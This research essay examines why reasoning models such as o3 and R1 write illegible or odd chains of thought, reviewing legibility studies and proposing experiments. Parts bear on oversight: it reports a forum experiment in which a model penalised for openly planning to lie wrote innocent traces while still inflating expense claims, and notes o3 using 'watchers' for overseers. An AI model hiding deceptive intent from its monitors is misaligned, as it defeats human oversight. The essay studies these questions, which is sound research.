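|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Before the rerun, Jose had recalled that the hosts with readable traces were the ones running a compressed version of the model. But both hosts in this comparison apparently stored the model's weights in the same compressed 8-bit format, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference.

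On the original host, 42 of the 60 most illegible traces led to a wrong answer. To check whether this was because the questions were hard, nostalgebraist compared R1's results on the same questions on another host. On questions whose original traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on the original host and 48% on the new one. Difficulty therefore can't explain all the errors, which strengthens the case against the original host. These questions were still harder than average, since R1's overall error rate on the new host was only 29%. A technical fault that worsens over a long calculation could therefore have contributed to Jose's finding that hard questions produce less legible traces.

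The rerun also casts doubt on the ranking of models. On the new host, R1 scored well below the 3.3 that Jose reported for its distilled students. Either the students write less clearly than R1, or Jose's figures for them are also flawed.

Jose accepted that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he should have tested how well R1 performed on each host instead of relying on the hosts' labels. He had also heard that the judge gave some traces high illegibility scores because they were hard to follow, even though their language was ordinary. But he did not accept that the illegible text was useless, since it might help a model reach the answer even if legible reasoning would have worked better. nostalgebraist agreed, and said he had meant only that R1 would have done better with legible text. He suspected that the gibberish did nothing, but he hadn't tested this.

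The cutting test and the repeated attempts used QwQ, so the R1 rerun doesn't directly overturn their results. Jose thinks the Qwen results depend less on the host, though he isn't confident.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar difficulties in reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and the limits of using a judge model to detect it. The researcher who wrote it adds, in a comment on Jose's study, that different judges gave inconsistent scores and that some may have been reacting to Chinese words that made sense in context.

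The same researcher gave QwQ complete traces to answer from and compared its accuracy on each question with its usual accuracy. Less legible traces led to more correct answers. The effect disappeared after adjusting for length, which suggests that the illegible traces helped because they were longer. Using whole traces avoids the damage caused by cutting them, but this method still can't separate the effect of the odd words from that of the useful steps around them.

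### Text left over from training

Text can also persist because it was once associated with success. A forum article named this vestigial reasoning, after organs that remain in a species after they have lost their use. Its example is a model trained to approve or reject loan applications under a hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a Canadian's application early in training. In four, it writes "The applicant is Canadian" and approves the loan. In the other 12 it leaves the sentence out and approves six times. The ten correct attempts each get an advantage of 0.77 and the six wrong ones get −1.29. The attempts with the sentence average 0.77, and those without it average

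(6 × 0.77 − 6 × 1.29)/12 ≈ −0.26.

Training therefore makes the sentence more common. The model also learns to connect "Canadian" in the application directly with approval. Once all 16 attempts are correct, with or without the sentence, every advantage is zero. The sentence no longer helps the model answer correctly, but the reward doesn't penalize it either.

An experimenter tested this by making the fully trained loan model answer without a trace. It gave mostly the same answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. Another forum user trained a model to file expense claims, rewarding it for getting more money and penalizing it for openly planning to lie. The model wrote innocent traces but still inflated the figures, and it kept inflating them when the user deleted the trace.

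Jose uses the term a little differently. A word could have no relevant meaning but still prompt the model's next useful step, or give it more computation, since the model runs once for every token. On this view, the odd text helps the model, but a reader learns nothing from it. A length penalty should remove text that does nothing, but it might keep a meaningless word that prompts a useful step.

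Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for unused reasoning on a larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, such as puzzles and matrix operations, with a reward for the answer alone. They then stopped each trace at successive tokens and compared the probability of the model's answer at that point with its probability after the whole trace. Their measure of causal importance averages the difference over the trace:

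importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T),

where p_k is the probability after k tokens, p_T is the probability after all T tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that doesn't depend on the order of the two. Importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18.

The measure can understate the value of a trace. If a model works out the answer in the first tenth of the trace and uses the rest to check it, most of the differences are close to zero, even though that first part was essential. Yu and colleagues therefore also trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where importance ended low and another model couldn't recover the answer from the trace alone, the models that reasoned scored about five points lower on average than those that answered directly. On the other tasks, they scored 18 points higher.

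So a reward for correct answers can leave a model writing reasoning it doesn't need. But the low-scoring traces were mostly vague restatements of the task, and the study did not test odd vocabulary. On eight of the tasks with little useful reasoning, fine-tuning on 64 traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning raised importance from about 0.05 to about 0.4 by the end of training, and accuracy also rose. This fits the argument that a model's initial traces shape what the reward later reinforces.

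It is still unclear whether the unusual text helps o3 reach its answer. Schoen and nostalgebraist agree that o3's repeated strings probably do nothing, but Schoen believes the rest of its odd text does contribute. The R1 results are irrelevant to o3, in nostalgebraist's view. In his experience, badly hosted R1 lapses into random words, sometimes in its answers, while o3's traces start peculiar but readable and become stranger as they go on.

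### Replacing only the odd words

A decisive test would replace the odd words without changing the text's length or the position of anything else, then measure the effect on the answer. The closest existing experiment replaced whole steps. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity to estimate when it had settled on an answer, then replaced later steps with other text of the same length. Accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more.

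But Li and colleagues chose the steps because the answer already seemed settled, so a small effect is what one would expect. A test of odd words has to choose them by their wording, without regard to the answer. An experimenter could use words that are far more common in the model's traces than in ordinary text, as "overshadow" is in o3's, and then try several replacements. The results would depend on what the words contribute:

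| The odd word contributes | Plain-English equivalent | Neutral filler | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its meaning | No change | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| A habitual cue for the next step | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| One more token of computation | No change | No change | Accuracy falls |
| Nothing | No change | No change | No change |

The equivalent and the filler must each have as many tokens as the original, or the edit will also change the trace's length. Deletion shortens the trace to test whether the extra computation matters. In the trajectory study, giving the models as many random tokens as the trace contained left accuracy close to its level without reasoning, so extra tokens alone did little for those models, though nobody had trained them to use such tokens.

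The odd words are hard to find. In one of Jose's examples, an almost unreadable passage contained the word "three", which was also the answer to the question. An editing program that treated the whole passage as nonsense would delete the answer. When he asked a Claude model to explain the passage, its reply was only that it was confused. Someone who had read other o3 traces might recognise "watchers" as a word for overseers, but a judge given only one trace would probably miss that meaning.

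The experimenter also has to control for any statement of the answer near the end of the trace. If the trace closes with "The answer is 16:15", the model can copy that time however the earlier words were edited, and the edit will appear harmless. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines this issue in school mathematics problems. Its experiments either remove the closing line or put a wrong number in it while leaving the correct steps in place. A test of odd words could similarly remove the closing line from both the original and the edited trace.

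Any edit also produces text the model would not have written, which can lower accuracy by itself. One control is to replace the same number of ordinary words at similar positions. The reader who objected to Jose's cut suggested having another model remove the nonsensical words, then training the original model on the edited traces. He gave a one in ten chance that this would lower performance by more than 3%. Jose expected a larger loss for traces as illegible as o3's, though smaller than the loss from his cut. Jose had planned a similar experiment but never ran it. Such training would test whether a model can learn to manage without the odd words, which is slightly different from whether it uses them now.

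Detecting a difference of three percentage points takes a fairly large experiment. If an edit changed whether the answer was right in 10% of traces, the experimenter would need about 870 pairs of original and edited traces for an 80% chance of finding the difference. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the experimenter would have to use several traces per question or add other tests.

*Thinking Without Words* (2026) deliberately trains models to reason in new tokens that aren't words. During training, a few of these tokens became much more common than the rest. Uneven use doesn't prove that the tokens mean anything, since a model could repeat some of them for no reason. The study therefore tests whether shuffling the tokens changes the answer, and the same test would work on the odd words in a natural trace.

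Outsiders can't run these tests on o3, because they would need its full traces and a way to make it answer from edited ones. They could start with the small models from the forum experiments, which wrote words like "Schedulers" in the middle of correct solutions. Those words are easy to identify, and anyone who repeats the training can edit the traces. But the unusual words in those experiments came from high temperature and a reward for unpredictable text, so even a clear result might not apply to o3's use of "marinade".

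## Why the causes are hard to separate, and which experiments could do it

Replacing the odd words in a trace would show what they do for the finished model, but not how the model came to use them. Whether or not a word is useful, it could have spread by chance during reinforcement learning or come from an older model's traces. Finding the cause requires following the style through training, or changing one part of the training and comparing the results. Nobody outside the companies that trained the models can do either for the best-known odd traces.

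### Only the finished model is public

A large model may go through midtraining and reinforcement learning several times, followed by safety training. If it goes through the first two three times each, an odd word could have entered at any of seven stages, and a later stage could then have made it common. An outsider who finds the word in the finished model can't infer which stage was responsible. Insiders can get this wrong too, as Schoen did at first with o3's repeated strings.

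Comparing two checkpoints from the same training run can reveal small changes. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) describes a vision model that reasons about an image, names a kind of object and draws a box around it. The paper compares the model before and after 500 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the box. Cases with a correct box but the wrong name rose from 4.01% to 4.98% of 10,000 test samples. The mismatch appeared in 229 samples and disappeared in 132, a difference too large to be chance. Testing only the finished model would have given a mismatch rate of about 5%, but not shown that the rate had risen.

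Using a wrong name is different from using strange wording, so this is related to language drift but not an example of it. The significance test also accounts only for the choice of test samples, so it can't show whether a second training run would have produced a change in the same direction.

### Summaries in place of traces

Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Many of the models return an empty block by default, and developers who ask for more get a summary written by a different model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, though OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens the model used. Anthropic's customers can also roughly estimate the length of the full reasoning, because Anthropic bills for it rather than for the summary.

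So outsiders can track changes in length, but not in wording, habits or meaning. A summary may be clear only because the summarizing model writes clearly. If summaries start to mention more checking after an update, the reasoning may have changed, or the company may have replaced the summarizer.

Apollo Research found a jump in the number of foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning, but the count can't show what caused it because OpenAI hasn't said what it changed in training.

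### The runs that last longest

Researchers often test whether reasoning becomes stranger as it goes on by comparing early text with late text, but few runs are long enough to include late text. When Carlon and colleagues tested models on GPQA Diamond, reasoning continued past 8,192 tokens in only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs and 9.1% of gpt-oss-20b's.

Suppose the 18.7% of runs that last beyond 8,192 tokens use clipped notes for half of their sentences throughout, and the other runs use them for a tenth. Notes then make up about 17% of sentences at the start, when every run contributes, and 50% after 8,192 tokens. The average almost triples because the shorter runs have ended, even though no run has changed its style.

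The same selection affects accuracy. Carlon and colleagues found that as the stopping point got later, accuracy improved across all runs but stayed flat or moved up and down among unfinished runs. Comparing two conditions leaves even fewer questions, because both runs have to be unfinished. When they compared Qwen3-14B with and without a token limit in its prompt, only 25 of the 198 GPQA questions still had both runs unfinished at 8,192 tokens, and only one did at 16,384.

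Comparing early and late text within each run avoids the problem, but it doesn't remove the effect of content, which also changes over the course of a trace.

### A teacher brings several differences at once

When a student changes after distillation, it is tempting to attribute the change to the teacher's style. But the teacher also differs from the student in ability, and its traces contain different steps and facts. In the simplest case, with no interactions,

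change in score = effect of style + effect of ability + effect of content.

An experiment with one teacher measures only the total change in the student's chain of thought. Adding another teacher gives a second measurement but also three new unknowns, because that teacher has its own style, ability and content.

A better approach is to rewrite the same text in different styles, as de la Fuente and Conmy did when they had several models reword the same advice. But a model asked to change only the wording may reorder steps or fill in missing ones, so the experimenter has to check that both versions contain the same reasoning.

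### Scores that depend on the reader

A legibility score depends heavily on the reader, as QwQ's results show. Jose's judge rated QwQ's traces less legible than those of the Claude models. Yet Roytburg and colleagues found that QwQ's traces were among the most useful to weaker models, although QwQ itself solved only 51% of the problems. Both rankings could be right, but one can't be used in place of the other, because the two studies used different questions and a trace can contain strange words and still lay out its steps well.

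Roytburg and colleagues also tried reward models, which score the quality of a response. The scores had a rank correlation of about −0.28 with usefulness to weaker models, which shrank to about −0.08 after adjusting for accuracy. A developer who chose traces by these scores would therefore put almost no selection pressure on usefulness to weaker models.

Sullivan and Koller averaged scores over three readers, reasoning that three different models were very unlikely to have drifted in the same way. Averaging reduces the influence of any one reader's quirks, but it can't remove weaknesses that the readers share. All three were small models that might lose track whenever a trace skips a step, so a low score could mean that the reasoning was terse or too hard for them, even if the language was ordinary. The company hosting the model can also affect the score, as the rerun of R1 showed.

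### One run per recipe

*PRIOR* (2026) shows how much results can vary between runs of the same recipe. It fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 vision-language model on two different sets of examples, then ran the same reinforcement learning three times from each starting point, with a reward for correct answers. Average accuracy was 69.6% from one start, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.19 points, and 67.5% from the other, with a standard deviation of 1.08 points. On a chart-reading test, the standard deviation from the weaker start was 3.4 points.

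The better start led in all three runs. Still, if the two starts were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time, according to a standard test on these averages. With only one run from each start, the experimenters could not have estimated the role of chance. Wording could vary more than accuracy does, because the reward constrains only accuracy.

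Outsiders have at most one run each of the o3 and R1-Zero recipes, so they can't tell whether another run would have produced the same language. Software bugs can also mislead them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* describes methods that seemed to beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Some of that advantage came from bugs in the training framework, and once researchers fixed them, the ordinary sequence did best.

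### Could any trace count against drift?

nostalgebraist complains that Schoen's way of reading the evidence can't go against him. If a model's traces are illegible, Schoen counts them as support for drift by default. If they are legible, he replies that the developer took countermeasures, or may have done. nostalgebraist's example is R1. Schoen first cited Jose's scores as evidence that its traces were illegible. Told that they were in fact readable, he answered that DeepSeek had applied countermeasures. nostalgebraist accepts that the evidence may simply be too messy to use, but in that case nobody should argue from it in either direction.

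Schoen's answer about R1 is reasonable, because DeepSeek documented its countermeasures. For models whose training is unknown, he says legible traces shouldn't count as evidence either way. He has also asked 1a3orn in return what evidence would show that the drift view was right.

Some invented numbers show why the hidden countermeasures matter so much. Suppose that, if Schoen is right, 20% of models stay legible without countermeasures and 90% with them. If developers apply countermeasures to a share c of models, then

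P(legible) = 0.2(1 − c) + 0.9c.

Suppose also that, if nostalgebraist is right, 80% of models are legible with or without countermeasures. When c is zero, a legible model is four times as probable on his view as on Schoen's. When c is one half, it is only about 1.5 times as probable, and when c is above about 0.86, it is slightly more probable on Schoen's view. Someone who chooses c after reading the traces can therefore make them support either view. To test the two views, researchers have to estimate c from what developers disclose, or use models whose training is public.

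The inheritance view has the same weakness. If an odd word appears in o3 and in no known human text, a supporter can suggest that it came from an unreleased predecessor or a private dataset. If a model's traces are clear, a supporter can say the model had a good starting point. A supporter can also adopt 1a3orn's suggestion that a flaw in training produced o3's repetitions, which is hard to test until someone identifies the flaw. Even when "watchers" and "aggregator" seem to change their meaning during o3's training, a supporter could say that the new usage was already in the earlier data and only became more common.

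Public training data would remove that option, since anyone could search it for the word. An experimenter testing the idea that style is a shallow habit also has to decide beforehand how many examples should be enough to restore the old style. Otherwise, if 50 examples fail, the idea's supporters can always ask for 500.

### Predictions for the same interventions

Each explanation becomes easier to test when it has to predict what happens after a particular change in training:

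| Intervention | Drift under answer-only reward | Inheritance from earlier text | Switchable habit | Where predictions agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the length penalty | Fuller sentences, but odd words still appear | Fewer clipped notes, but inherited odd words remain | A fuller style returns, with ability intact | Drift and inheritance: odd words remain |
| Start from traces in another style | Runs move away from either starting style | Each run keeps its starting style | Each run keeps its starting style until a cue changes it | Inheritance and habit |
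| Repeat with new random seeds | Different odd words in each run | The same odd words in each run | The same existing styles, perhaps in different proportions | Inheritance and habit: nothing new appears |
| Restore the old style with a few examples | No firm prediction, but harder if the model relies on new meanings | No firm prediction | Old style returns quickly and accuracy survives | Drift and inheritance: neither rules out success |
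| Distil from a teacher before and after its reinforcement learning | Only the later teacher passes on odd words | Both teachers pass them on | The student adopts either style and can drop it again | All three: the student copies the later teacher |

Repeating the training with new seeds and starting styles would best distinguish drift from inheritance. Trying to restore the old style tests whether the change was shallow, whatever its origin. A style could appear through drift, pass to the next model by inheritance and still be easy to switch off, so evidence that the change is a habit wouldn't rule out drift or inheritance.

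An odd word that recurs across seeds may not be inherited, because several runs might discover it independently if it helps the model solve problems. The word-replacement test could detect that. When two students are distilled from different checkpoints of one teacher, the later checkpoint is also better at the task because of reinforcement learning, so the experimenter should train both students only on problems that both checkpoints solved.

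### A factorial experiment on one open model

An experimenter could test several of these predictions on one open base model. Olmo 3 would be a good candidate because its training data is public, so anyone could search it for an odd word. The experimenter would first write two sets of traces for the same problems, with the same steps and answers, one in full sentences and the other in clipped notes.

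Each set could also contain a few harmless marker words. One set might use "lantern" to mean a check, and the other might use "gravel". If a model trained on the first set later uses "lantern" this way, the word came from that set. An odd word is new if it appears in neither set and is not used that way in the pretraining data.

The experimenter would briefly fine-tune some copies of the base model on the full sentences and others on the notes. Half of each group would then continue supervised training on more traces in the same style, while the other half would get reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer. In each of these four groups, half the runs would also face pressure to be brief. Reinforcement learning would apply it through a length penalty. Supervised training has no reward to reduce, so it would use the shortest correct traces instead.

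This gives two starting styles, two kinds of training and two levels of length pressure, or eight conditions. With five seeds for each, the experiment needs 40 runs, compared with Sullivan and Koller's 30. Every run contributes to all three comparisons. If the share of odd words varies between runs with standard deviation s, then comparing the 20 supervised runs with the 20 reinforcement learning runs has a standard error of

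s √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32s.

The difference between two conditions, with five runs each, has a standard error of about 0.63s, where s is the standard deviation between runs. These smaller comparisons are still necessary because a length penalty might change the chain of thought's language only in reinforcement learning.

Saving every checkpoint would let the experimenter see when each word appeared and compare runs at equal accuracy. It would also help to use several judges and some human readers, and to count the planted words directly, which needs no judge.

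### Which parts researchers have already tried

Sullivan and Koller's experiment comes closest so far to separating the causes, and their code is public. The experiment compares supervised with outcome training, but every prompt contained the same two worked examples, which gave the models a common style to imitate. Responses were also limited to 256 tokens, which put some pressure on every run to be brief. Sullivan and Koller think that Gemma drifted less than Llama because the task was too hard for Gemma, so it earned few rewards that could change its weights. The larger experiment therefore needs problems that the base model solves sometimes but not reliably.

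Ren and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained it with supervised learning and, separately, with reinforcement learning, using the same questions and maximum response length. They repeated the supervised run with three seeds and tracked reasoning habits across its checkpoints, counting correct and incorrect traces separately. Their experiment compares the two training methods at a more useful scale, from a single starting model.

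In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model's starting point strongly affected whether it kept reasoning during outcome-based reinforcement learning. A Qwen3 model that went straight into this training stopped reasoning partway through and repeated three or four sentences before each answer. Models that had first learned from reasoning traces kept writing coherent ones. This held even for synthetic traces that had barely improved accuracy before reinforcement learning, which suggests that the traces taught the model a way of writing more than new ability. The result is good evidence for nostalgebraist's view of starting points, although the experiment compared training on traces with no such training, rather than one style of trace with another. A different reinforcement learning algorithm made the traces shrink even after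 supervised training, so experiments that compare starting points need to use the same algorithm for each.

For the length penalty, *ExpThink* (2026) varied one setting of the reward and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. At one extreme, responses fell from about 7,600 tokens to under 500 within 100 training steps, and accuracy on a mathematics test dropped from about 55% to below 35%. A more moderate setting cut responses to about 2,600 tokens while accuracy rose above 65%. These measurements cover length and accuracy but not wording. They show that an experiment on wording should use a moderate penalty, because a model that has stopped solving problems may write strangely for that reason alone.

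Before reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the reasoning text, without the final answers, of 2, 8, 64 or 512 traces from a stronger model. An experimenter could test restoration by fine-tuning on the same four amounts after the main training, with traces in each model's original style. Leaving out the answers makes it less likely that a recovery in accuracy comes from learning them.

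### How to read the results

New odd words that appear in the reinforcement learning runs but not in the supervised ones, and that differ from seed to seed, would be strong evidence for drift. If they appear only with the length penalty, an answer-only reward isn't enough to cause them. If the supervised runs produce just as many, the lack of a reward for ordinary language can't be the main cause.

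The results would support inheritance if each model kept its starting style and marker words through reinforcement learning and nothing new appeared. If models from both starts ended up writing the same way, the starting traces would matter less than nostalgebraist thinks. The common style might come from pretraining or from the reward, and comparing the runs with and without a length penalty would help tell which.

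If 8 or 64 examples bring back the old style and the model keeps the accuracy it gained from reinforcement learning, the change was a shallow habit. If the old style returns but accuracy falls towards its earlier level, the new style probably contributed to the gain. If the new style persists after all 512 examples, that would be evidence against the habit explanation, at least for that model.

A result with no new language would be the hardest to apply to o3. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their small models never became as illegible as some large ones, and 40 runs at the scale of o3 would cost far too much. For much less money, OpenAI could count words like "marinade" in the o3 checkpoints it has already studied, compare the counts before and after every stage of training, and search the training data for the earliest use.
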